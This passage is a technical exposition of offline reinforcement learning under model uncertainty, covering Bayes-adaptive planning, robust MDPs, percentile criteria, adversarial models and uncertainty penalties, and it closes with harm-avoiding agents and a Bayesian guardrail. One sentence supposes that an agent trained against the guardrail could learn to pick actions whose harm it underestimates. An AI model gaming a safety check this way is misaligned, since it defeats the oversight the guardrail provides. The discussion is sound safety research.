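$$\Pr\big((s',T')\mid(s,T),a\big)=\mathbb 1[T'=T]\;T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[T'=T]$ is 1 if the dynamics stay the same and 0 otherwise. A policy's return in this problem is its average return over the belief, $\mathbb E_{T\sim b}[J(\pi,T)]$, so solving the problem is the same as maximising that average.

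An older description replaces the hidden dynamics with the agent's belief about them. Control theorists were studying problems of this kind around 1960, and researchers on POMDPs later turned them into ordinary MDPs whose states are beliefs. Michael Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal Learning*, is the usual reference for the version with unknown dynamics, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state is the pair $(s,b)$. In the form that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use (written here for a known reward), the best Q-values satisfy

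$$Q^*(s,b,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T_b(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^*(s',b',a')$$

Here $\bar T_b$ is the predictive dynamics under the current belief, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent observes the transition from $s$ to $s'$.

Apart from the $b'$ on the right, this is the Bellman equation for planning in the predictive dynamics. Replacing $b'$ with $b$ gives a common shortcut that *EUBRL* (2025) calls the mean MDP. An agent that uses it can still update its belief between rounds of planning, but its plans don't account for what it will learn later, so it assigns no value to the information an action would provide.

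Agents use the shortcut because the exact problem is very large. If the agent at the fork took only the new road, its belief after $k$ journeys would depend only on the number of successes, so there would be $k+1$ possible beliefs. For a robot with continuous measurements, however, almost every history leads to a different belief. *EUBRL* describes exact planning as typically intractable.

### What a memoryless policy misses

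How much of its history does the agent need to remember? Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, answer with a quantity they call the relative belief, $b(h)$. For each candidate it is the current probability divided by the probability at the start of the episode. Writing $b_h(T)$ for the belief after history $h$ and $w_h(T)$ for the relative belief,

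$$w_h(T)=\frac{b_h(T)}{b(T)},\qquad w_{h'}(T)\;\propto\;T(s'\mid s,a)\,w_h(T)$$

where $h'$ is the history extended by one transition. Every candidate starts at 1. Each transition then multiplies a candidate's factor by the probability that the candidate gave to what happened, and a rescaling keeps the average factor at 1 under the original belief. After a failure on the new road, the factors are 2.42, 1.21 and 0.30. This is a reweighting of the belief by evidence.

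Ghosh and colleagues prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and these factors. At each point it chooses the action with the highest reweighted average of the candidates' Q-values. For the new road after one failure, that average is

$$0.2\times2.42\times20+0.3\times1.21\times60+0.5\times0.30\times90\approx45$$

A policy without memory has no access to the factors, and they show that it can perform much worse as a result. Their example is a corridor with positions from $-n$ to $n$. The agent starts in the middle, receives a reward of $-1$ per step, and believes with equal probability that the exit is at the left end or the right end. An adaptive agent walks to one end and turns round if there is no exit. This takes $n$ steps if it guessed right and $3n$ if it didn't, for an average of $2n$. A memoryless agent can't remember whether it has already tried one end. If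 it always goes right, it may never get out, so it has to choose its direction at random at each position, and it needs at least $n^2/2$ steps on average. For $n=100$, the adaptive agent averages 200 steps and the memoryless agent at least 5,000.

The same difficulty arises in tasks where an image contains all the information the agent needs. In a 2021 paper, Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess an image's label until it was right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm, trained on a limited set of images, learned to guess the most likely label. When it misread a new image, it repeated the same wrong label indefinitely. A policy that tried the labels in order of likelihood did much better, although both policies were perfect on the training images.

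In the 2022 paper's locked-doors experiment, the agent also has to move. It has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A photograph of an airplane, car, ship or truck indicates which one. Ghosh and colleagues trained ensembles of five value functions and compared several ways of using them. The adaptive policy had the highest success rate, and it often got out even when only one of the five value functions matched the photograph to the right door. It also learned to try nearby doors before more likely ones farther away.

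A conservative policy, which subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from each action's value, did worse than a single value function. Sometimes it didn't try any door. In one case, one value function favoured going right and another favoured going up, so every useful move was penalised and standing still scored highest.

An agent that tries a locked door learns that it is shut whether or not it was seeking information. Ni and colleagues use a two-armed slot machine to test whether an agent will seek information out. The machine pays 1 or 0 on each of 100 pulls. The dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, which pays 1 half the time. At test time, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always pulls arm 0, while one that maximises average return tries arm 1 for a while and then settles on the better arm. The agent that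 explored earned slightly less than the penalised agent when arm 1 was worse, and much more when arm 1 was better.

A rough calculation shows why the agent risks much less by trying arm 1 than it could gain. Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 ten times and then knows which arm is better. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.01, the agent collects about 45 instead of 50. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.99, it collects 99. The possible loss from testing arm 1 is fixed, while the possible gain grows with the number of pulls left, so an agent with only a few pulls would gain much less. The result also depends on the prior, because an agent whose ensemble agreed that arm 1 was bad would never have tried it.

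### Approximating the best policy

One way to make a policy adaptive is to train a recurrent network, which keeps an internal summary of the episode and updates it at every step. Ni and colleagues train such a policy in NEUBAY on rollouts that each use one ensemble member throughout. The policy can get more reward by identifying that member from the early steps, so training encourages it to learn something like a belief, although none is computed explicitly. Without memory, NEUBAY's average score fell on three of four benchmark groups and rose slightly on the fourth.

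APE-V, the algorithm from the locked-doors experiment, keeps an explicit belief but has no model of the dynamics. It trains $n$ value functions $\hat Q_1,\dots,\hat Q_n$, each standing for one candidate, and gives each the weight $1/n$ at the start of an episode. Bayes' rule calls for the probability of each observed transition, which a value function doesn't supply. Ghosh and colleagues substitute a measure of how badly the transition fits that function's own predictions:

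$$\log\hat P_k(s',r\mid s,a)=-\Big(\hat Q_k(s,b,a)-\big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[\hat Q_k(s',b,a')]\big)\Big)^2$$

A value function that was off by 2 therefore loses about 20 times as much weight as one that was off by 1. The value functions and the policy both take the current weights as input, and training covers many possible weightings. The training targets use the weights after the next transition, so the policy can learn that information is useful. The substitute is crude because rescaling the rewards would change how fast the belief moves.

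Chen and colleagues instead search through possible futures with BA-MCTS, an algorithm that builds a tree in which every node holds a history and the resulting belief. Each simulation repeatedly chooses an action, draws the next state from the ensemble's belief-weighted predictions and updates the belief. It stops at a fixed depth, where a learned value function estimates the return beyond that point. Later simulations concentrate on actions that have done well. Because states and actions are continuous, the tree starts with a few of each and adds more as a node is visited more often. A policy network then learns from the search results, so the agent doesn't have to search when it is deployed.

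In their tests, updating the belief made the model's predictions more accurate on 10 of 12 datasets, compared with weighting all members equally. BA-MCTS starts each rollout from a state in the dataset and first updates the belief on the recorded steps that led there, which are real evidence about the environment. The imagined transitions that follow contain no new evidence, so they can't explain the improvement alone. Updating on them only keeps a rollout consistent with one candidate, as in the example of the two crossings.

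*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RefPlan, a method that plans during deployment. An encoder network turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a vector $m$ that describes the environment, and a second network predicts next states and rewards for any given $m$. At every step, RefPlan draws several values of $m$ from this distribution. For each value, it simulates many action sequences proposed by a policy trained offline and averages them with weights that increase exponentially with their returns. It then averages the results over the draws of $m$ and carries out the first action of the resulting sequence.

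This can help when the environment has changed since the data were recorded. Jeong and colleagues put a simulated running robot on a steep slope, where its offline policy averaged a return of 2,123. Planning without a belief raised that to 3,245, and RefPlan raised it to 6,238. With a disabled joint, though, the two planners had similar returns of 6,088 and 6,190.

RefPlan takes two shortcuts that could matter in other problems. First, each simulated plan treats its $m$ as known and fixed, so the agent reacts to evidence but has no reason to seek it. Second, RefPlan averages plans, and the average of good plans isn't always good. If half the draws favour passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average plan goes straight into it. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that sampling a plan directly may be better in problems with several distinct solutions.

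### The argument for averaging

The case for maximising the belief average has three premises:

1. The agent's belief is sound.
2. Average return is what matters.
3. The agent can correct its mistakes.

The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that if the true dynamics are drawn from the agent's prior, the policy that is optimal in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected return of any policy. The third premise is needed because the first is never quite true.

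A robot's real environment isn't drawn from a prior, and Bayes' rule can't add a candidate that the ensemble lacks. The belief can also become confident quickly. If one member gives each observed transition twice the probability that another does, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1,024 in ten steps, even if both are wrong. Chen and colleagues note that there may be regions where no member predicts well, so they subtract a penalty for disagreement about value. Removing the penalty lowered their average score. RefPlan also has a penalty, and Ni and colleagues point out that APE-V trains its value functions on the lowest prediction in an ensemble. NEUBAY uses no such safeguard and is competitive with the leading conservative methods, so not every method needs one, but most methods built on the Bayesian argument don't fully rely on it.

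A wrong belief may do little harm if the agent can change course. Suppose the new road is closed, so $p$ is 0, which is not one of the three candidates. The agent takes the new road, fails and switches to the canal road. It now puts the most weight on $p=0.2$, which is false, but it still makes the right choice.

The second premise concerns values more than facts. Ni and colleagues describe the average as ambiguity-neutral, a term from economics for treating uncertainty about the odds like any other uncertainty. The adaptive plan's average of 137.25 includes a return of 68 if $p=0.2$. The agent can't make up for this low return by repeating the journey many times, as it could with ordinary bad luck, because the true $p$ would be the same every time. It could learn to avoid the new road, but an agent that has to earn at least 100 over these two days should take the canal road today.

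To test the third premise, suppose that a failure on the new road wrecks the agent's vehicle and rules out a second journey. Planning to take the new road on both days, if the vehicle survives the first, now averages $67+52.1=119.1$. The best plan is to take the canal road today, and the new road tomorrow only if the canal road ended at the right junction. This plan still averages 127.5. So an agent that maximises the average becomes more careful without any penalty or worst-case planning, as long as its candidate dynamics include the wreck.

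If they don't, the agent has no reason to be careful. With 100 days instead of two, an agent that tries the new road on the first day and wrecks its vehicle forgoes 99 journeys worth at least 55 each, or at least 5,445 in total. The wreck itself is the observation that would have corrected its belief. If the vehicle had survived the failure, the agent would have lost only the 55 it could have earned on the canal road that day.

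The experiments that most clearly favour adaptation all involve mistakes that do little harm. Trying a locked door wastes a few steps, and a bad pull loses at most one payout. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a driver who tries a side street that may be faster and can return to the main road if it isn't. These examples show that a memoryless policy can be needlessly bad, but they can't show that experimenting is safe where failure is permanent. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back penalties in safety-critical settings.

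Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should produce a good starting point for that learning instead of a finished policy. A policy that keeps learning needs memory, and it must try uncertain actions and revise its behaviour when they fail.

They consider the objection that caution should come first, both for safety and because value estimates for untried actions tend to be too high. They reply that too much caution rules out actions the agent would need to try later, and that long rollouts can also control the overestimates. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. That seems right, but the wrecked vehicle suggests that how much is needed depends on which failures are permanent as well as on how uncertain the agent is.

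Another objection is that adaptation should be left to online learning, which can start from any reasonable policy. Ni and colleagues agree for cases where interaction is plentiful. Where it is scarce, they argue, a policy that almost never takes an action will rarely produce data showing that the action is good, and more training may narrow the policy's behaviour further.

Many offline methods use histories or plan at test time, which some would count as adapting. Arguably, though, these methods mostly choose among behaviours found in the dataset, and nothing in their training preserves the capacity to explore. Existing results make it hard to tell whether preserving that capacity helps outside simple problems. Ni and colleagues observe that standard benchmarks rarely measure improvement during deployment, and propose scoring a policy over several consecutive episodes, both in environments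 that match the data and in environments that have changed.

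## Planning for the worst case over a set of dynamics

Worst-case planning needs only an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, which contains the dynamics that the agent wants to guard against. Unlike averaging over a belief, it does not require a weight for each candidate.

A robust MDP is a decision problem with a set of possible dynamics in place of known dynamics. Its solution is the policy with the highest minimum return over the set. The set typically contains all dynamics whose probabilities are within some distance of the observed frequencies, and this distance is smaller where there are more data.

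*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, then an adversary picks the dynamics in $\mathcal U$ that are worst for that policy. The adversary is only a way to picture the minimum, and the method does not assume that the environment is hostile.

### Rectangular sets

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed that a robust MDP is not much harder to solve than an ordinary one if the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action. This property is called rectangularity because, if two probabilities can each lie anywhere in their own interval, the possible pairs form a rectangle. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the result to sets in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions available there. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty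 Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) describes this as the more general assumption.

Let $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ be the next-state distributions that the set allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The robust Bellman backup is

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{T\in\,\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}T(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

This backup differs from the ordinary one only by the minimum in front of the sum. At the fork, it assigns each road its worst-case value from the first comparison, so the fork's value is 55, the worst-case value of the canal road.

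Rectangularity justifies taking each minimum separately. Lowering the value of one state can only lower the values of the states that lead to it, so the adversary does best by making every value as low as possible. A rectangular set lets it do this in every state at once. If its choices in different states were linked, making one state worse might make another better, and its best compromise would depend on how often the policy visits each.

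Repeated backups also converge, although the adversary's choice changes with $V$. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in every state. Under the distribution that is worst for $W$, the average of $V$ is at most $d$ higher than the average of $W$. The minimum for $V$ is no higher than this average of $V$, so it is at most $d$ higher than the minimum for $W$. The same holds with $V$ and $W$ swapped, so the two minima differ by at most $d$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks the gap as in an ordinary backup.

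For a fixed memoryless policy, the adversary solves an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the distributions in $\mathcal U_{s,a}$. This MDP has an optimal memoryless solution, so the adversary gains nothing by changing the dynamics over time. This differs from sampling from a belief, where keeping one model throughout gave the same policy a different value than redrawing the model at every step.

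A rectangular set may have to include dynamics that the agent has ruled out. In the agent's belief, the canal road ends at the right junction only if $p=0.9$. A rectangular set that contains the three candidates must also allow the right junction together with $p=0.2$, so the agent can no longer use one road to learn about another. The earlier two-day plan takes the canal road today, and the new road tomorrow only if the canal road ended at the right junction. Its worst case is 110 over the three candidates, but $55+20=75$ over the rectangular set, because the adversary can send the agent to the right junction and then make the new road bad.

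A rectangular set also allows every estimate to be at its pessimistic end at the same time. If an agent has independent beliefs about ten roads, the probability that all ten are below their 5% quantiles is about one in ten trillion, but a worst-case planner whose set extends down to those quantiles plans as if all ten were at them.

### When the adversary's choices are linked

Acting randomly can help in the worst case when the adversary's choices for different actions are linked. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, each of which leads to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, and then returns to choose again. A leads to the good state with probability $q$ and B with probability $1-q$. The adversary chooses $q$, so it can't make both actions bad at once. An agent that always takes A gets nothing if $q=0$, but one that flips a coin each time reaches the good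 state half the time whatever $q$ is.

Memory may also improve the worst-case return. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses this problem with $q$ restricted to 0 or 1, so one attempt reveals which action is good. With $\gamma=0.9$, flipping a coin every time gives a worst-case return of 2.37, while flipping once and then using what that attempt revealed gives 4.29. This advantage disappears if $q$ can also take values between 0 and 1, because at $q=0.5$ there is nothing to learn.

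Planning is harder still when the dynamics of different states are linked. The best policy may then depend on where the agent is likely to start, and even calculating the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip through a network can visit every place exactly once.

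Suppose the agent has no choices to make, starts at one of $n$ places, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there. The adversary sets the probability of moving along each link, but the probabilities of the links into each place must also add up to 1. To minimise the return, it tries to keep the agent away from the starting place. The restriction limits the average time between visits to $n$ steps, so the return can't fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It reaches that value only if every trip back to the start takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip that visits every place once. Anyone who could always calculate the worst case could therefore tell whether such a round trip exists.

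*Robust Markov Decision Processes* also proves that the rectangularity condition cannot be weakened much. The robust backup gives the right answer for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set, together with all mixtures of its members, is rectangular at least by state. The backup minimises separately at each state, so it always solves the problem for the rectangular version of the set. Particular problems can still have structure that makes them easier.

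### The argument for maximising the minimum

Why should an agent care about the worst member of a set? The usual argument is statistical:

1. The set contains the true dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$.
2. If it does, the true return of any policy is at least that policy's minimum over the set.
3. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the true return, and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.
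4. So the agent should choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

Step 3 follows from the first two, even though the agent chooses its policy after constructing the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, the bounds for all policies hold at once, so searching through more policies doesn't make the bound less reliable. By contrast, picking the highest of a hundred noisy estimates led to a road that looked worth 75 but was worth 50.

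Satisfying Step 1 can require wide intervals. Suppose the dataset contains 60 successes in 80 journeys on the new road. Hoeffding's inequality, which requires no prior, gives a 90% confidence interval for $p$ that starts at 0.61, so the new road is worth at least 61 and beats the canal road. But if the agent wants 90% confidence that its intervals for a thousand state-action pairs are all correct, it would normally divide the permitted 10% chance of error among them. The interval for the new road then starts at 0.50, and the agent takes the canal road because it is unsure about places it may never visit.

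The set of dynamics has to allow every outcome for an action with no data. In the slot-machine problem of Ni and colleagues, one arm is missing from the data. In the worst case that arm never pays out, so a worst-case planner never tries it, no matter how many pulls remain.

Step 4 is a judgement about what to value, and Guo and colleagues object to it because a worst-case planner relies on a single pessimistic model. Several policies may do equally well under that model and very differently under the others, but the minimum ranks them the same. Breaking ties by the average would help only with exact ties. A policy that scored 1 lower than another under the worst model and 35 higher under every other model would still be rejected.

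The planner also ignores how probable the worst model is. Suppose the candidate $p=0.2$ had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2, with the rest divided between the other two candidates in the same proportions as before. The new road's average would be about 79, but an agent with all three candidates in its set would still take the canal road, which averages 24 less.

One remedy is to leave out improbable models, but the agent's choice then depends on which models remain in the set. With the original weights, dropping $p=0.2$ switches the agent to the new road, as before, although the two remaining candidates hold only 80% of the belief. The new road's minimum over this smaller set is 60, and it would still be 60 if the omitted candidate made the road worth $-1{,}000$. This should be acceptable to an agent that needs 80% confidence and doesn't care what happens otherwise, but few agents are in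 that position.

So the argument establishes a valid bound without showing that maximising it is wise. It has most force for an agent that trusts its set but not the weights within it, or that has to reach some minimum return. (A reward penalty can express a softer version of the same caution, as can the reweighted belief that Guo and colleagues propose.)

### Sets built from a posterior

If the agent has a posterior, it can state directly how much confidence it wants. Delage and Mannor did this with their percentile criterion, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents as

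$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{T\sim b}\big(J(\pi,T)\ge y\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The agent looks for the highest return $y$ that some policy reaches with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the belief. In the three-road example, the new road scores 60 at $\delta=0.2$ and 20 at $\delta=0.1$. The criterion doesn't need an uncertainty set, but Delage and Mannor showed that optimising it is NP-hard in general. They also found an easier function to maximise, whose solution approaches the best one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{\delta N}$, where $N$ measures the amount of data. Halving $\delta$ therefore requires about twice as much data for the same accuracy.

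*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) uses rectangular sets as a tractable approximation. The agent finds a set that contains enough of the posterior, then runs the robust backup. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) builds such sets by looking for the smallest one around the average next-state probabilities. The size has no formula, so the method estimates it from posterior samples. If the prior is informative, the resulting sets can be much less conservative than sets based on Hoeffding's inequality, but they take more computation.

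In the example where six of eight recorded journeys on the new road succeeded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% interval for the success probability from 0.32 to 1. The smallest interval centred on the mean of the Beta$(7,3)$ posterior that contains 90% of its probability runs from about 0.48 to 0.92. Using this interval instead of Hoeffding's raises the new road's guaranteed value from 32 to 48.

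But 48 is still lower than it needs to be. The interval leaves out about 7% of the posterior at the bottom and 3% at the top, where the new road does well. With 90% probability, the new road is worth at least about 51. An agent choosing between it and the known road, which is worth 50, would take the new road under the percentile criterion but the known road when planning for the worst case over the set.

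Guo and colleagues describe this as a general problem with fixing the set before the policy is known. The ideal set for a given policy would leave out exactly the share $\delta$ of dynamics under which that policy does worst, so that the policy's minimum return over the set would be its $\delta$-quantile. A different policy may do worst under different dynamics, so the ideal set would have to change during planning. A fixed set uses some of the share $\delta$ to exclude dynamics that do the policy no harm, which makes the agent more cautious than $\delta$ requires.

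*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise questions whether regions chosen for their posterior probability are the best sets, and gives an example in which they are too conservative. Letting the set depend on the policy would fix this, but the agent would still optimize a single quantile and ignore everything below it.

### Training the model as an adversary

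An agent with a neural model can't list an interval for every state and action. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) instead trains the learned model to be the adversary. RAMBO alternates between improving the policy in the model and changing the model to make the policy do worse, while keeping it close to the data. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the model's side of the problem as

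$$\min_T\;V_T^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a),\,T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\Big]\le\xi$$

Here $\hat T$ is the model that best fits the dataset $\mathcal D$, $V_T^\pi$ is the policy's value under $T$, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In practice, RAMBO replaces the constraint with a weighted sum and trains the model to minimise $\lambda V_T^\pi$ minus the log-likelihood of the data, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the adversary stronger.

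RAMBO achieved the best results of its time on standard benchmarks, but it isn't clear that the adversary was responsible. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that the published setting for $\lambda$ was only 0.0003. On a dataset from a simulated running robot, they found no clear difference between the estimated values at $\lambda=0$ (no adversary), 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates diverged to very negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded. If this is typical, hardly any setting of $\lambda$ let the adversary affect the estimates without making them diverge.

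This happens partly because the constraint limits changes to the model only at states and actions in the dataset, so elsewhere the adversary can lower the value almost without limit. ROMI, a method by Qiao and colleagues, applies pessimism only to recorded transitions. It takes each recorded next state $s'$, looks at randomly perturbed states within a distance $\xi$ of it, and trains the model to predict a state about as bad as the worst of them. The distance $\xi$ therefore sets the degree of caution directly. A second network adjusts how much each recorded transition counts, so that the predictions remain realistic over several steps.

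Qiao and colleagues derive their method by treating the worst nearby state as equivalent to the worst case over a set of dynamics. This equivalence strictly requires a limit on how far any outcome can move. Their definition limits only the average distance, which would let the adversary move a small amount of probability very far.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises RAMBO's alternating updates. In the problem with actions A and B, when the agent takes A, the adversary makes A bad. The agent then switches to B, the adversary makes B bad, and the cycle can repeat forever without finding the coin flip. The paper's algorithm, ROMBRL, treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower. When it updates the policy, it includes an estimate of how the worst-case model will change in response.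 Under certain conditions, updates of this kind converge to a local solution if they start close enough to it.

ROMBRL's guarantee assumes that the uncertainty set contains the true dynamics, which is step 1 of the statistical argument. For finite problems, Chen and colleagues derive a set size that ensures this with a chosen probability. Their result for continuous states requires every recorded state-action pair to recur many times, which hardly ever happens in a robot's measurements.

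Another reason to plan for the worst case, given in the ROMBRL paper, is that the environment may change after training. In the paper's experiments, adding random noise to state transitions, with a standard deviation of 5% of each state's change, considerably lowered the scores of leading offline methods. ROMBRL did better than those methods under noise and about as well without it.

### Avoiding unprecedented events

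An agent may have no reason for caution if none of its candidate dynamics includes the disaster, as in the example of the wrecked vehicle. Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* with an idealised agent whose set of models is so rich that some model treats almost any new event as a disaster.

The agent selects models in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest minimum return over those models. On the three roads, it takes the new road if $\beta$ is below 0.8 and the canal road otherwise. The models may depend on the entire history, so the environment doesn't have to be an MDP.

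A planner this cautious would rarely explore, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, make a decision for it. The agent samples a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the mentor's value. It defers to the mentor when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero.

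Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$. The proof introduces another model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and $c_E$ is the ratio of its prior weight to that of $\mu$.

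Until $E$ happens, both models predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule keeps their weights in the same ratio. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far below its initial value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or recognise it in advance.

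The threshold can be very close to 1. If $w(\mu)=0.001$ and $c_E=0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act first can raise the weight on the true model. But it can't raise $c_E$, because no data from before $E$ distinguish the two models.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the model class and that a computation within set limits can detect $E$. It applies equally to harmful and beneficial events. Computing the agent's posterior is intractable in general, so the agent can't be built as described, and an ensemble of a hundred networks would not contain a counterpart to $\mu_E$ for every possible disaster. The agent can still do better than copy its mentor. If the mentor picks heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent ends up picking heads more than half the time, whatever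 $\beta$ is.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst case to check individual actions rather than to choose a policy. Its guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

Suppose failing on the new road counts as harm. Its probability is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1 under the three candidates, and 0.33 on average. If observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues take the candidate with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and use its harm probability as the bound. The products are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.05, so they take $p=0.2$ and the bound is 0.8. They prove that after enough data the true harm probability can't exceed this bound, but they don't show how much data is enough.

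An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't get independent data. In this case, a candidate is kept if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all likelier candidates, and the bound is the highest harm probability among those kept. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true candidate, the bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a prior weight of 0.2 and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.01, which keeps all three candidates. The agent doesn't know which candidate is true, so it has to assume something about the true candidate's prior weight to set $\alpha$.

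Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average harm probability. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when its rejection threshold was strict. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst case when the agent has an exact posterior over a small, correct set of candidates.

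Planning for the worst case has a clearer advantage over averaging when the data can't distinguish between two candidate theories. Suppose one theory predicts harm whenever it occurs, and another predicts it only when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, so an average over them would depend on their prior weights. A guardrail that keeps both theories can reject an action that tampers with the sensor if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

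In practice a neural network would have to estimate these bounds, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's errors. An agent trained to get actions past such a guardrail might learn to choose those whose harm the network underestimates, much as the Doom controller found movements that made its model's fireballs vanish.

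## Penalising actions whose outcomes are uncertain

A worst-case planner has to search a set of possible dynamics for the worst one. Penalised planning avoids this search because the agent plans in a single learned model, using any standard algorithm, and penalises actions with high uncertainty $u(s,a)$.

Two methods of this kind appeared in May 2020. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts an uncertainty penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sends the agent to a low-reward absorbing state whenever it tries an action whose outcome is too uncertain.

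### A deduction or a dead end

MOPO trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over next states. It sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. The policy then trains on short rollouts, typically one to five steps long, that start from states in the dataset.

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In theory, a pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model puts at most a share $\eta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. In practice, MOReL compares the predictions of four networks and treats the pair as unknown if any two differ by more than a threshold. Unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. If $\kappa$ is as large as the largest possible reward, HALT is as bad as the worst possible future.

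Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer penalty because the agent can cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states. MOReL's dead end prevents this, but it also keeps the agent from relying on value estimates from uncertain regions. Ni and colleagues think this explains why MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite large accumulated errors. MOReL averaged 64 on twelve standard datasets and MOPO averaged 37, but they also use different training algorithms, so the scores don't show which kind of penalty is better.

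*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder dead end, in which a rollout stops when it enters an uncertain region. This is equivalent to MOReL with a reward of zero in HALT. I would be careful with it when rewards are negative. In the corridor where every step has a reward of −1, stopping early would increase the rollout's total reward by avoiding further negative rewards.

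### Why a penalty can give a lower bound

Yu and colleagues use a lemma to bound the error in a policy's value when the agent computes it with $\hat T$ but the true dynamics are $T$. In the lemma, they replace one set of dynamics with the other one step at a time.

Let $W_j$ be the policy's return if the first $j$ steps follow $\hat T$ and all later steps follow $T$. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in the dynamics of only one step, after which both continue in the true environment. If that step starts with action $a$ in state $s$, the difference it makes, before discounting, is

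$$G(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[\hat T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V_T^\pi(s')$$

where $V_T^\pi$ is the policy's value in the true environment. Adding up the differences gives

$$J(\pi,\hat T)-J(\pi,T)=\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation is over states that the policy visits in the model, so the agent can generate them. But the agent can't compute $G$ because it doesn't know $T$ or $V_T^\pi$.

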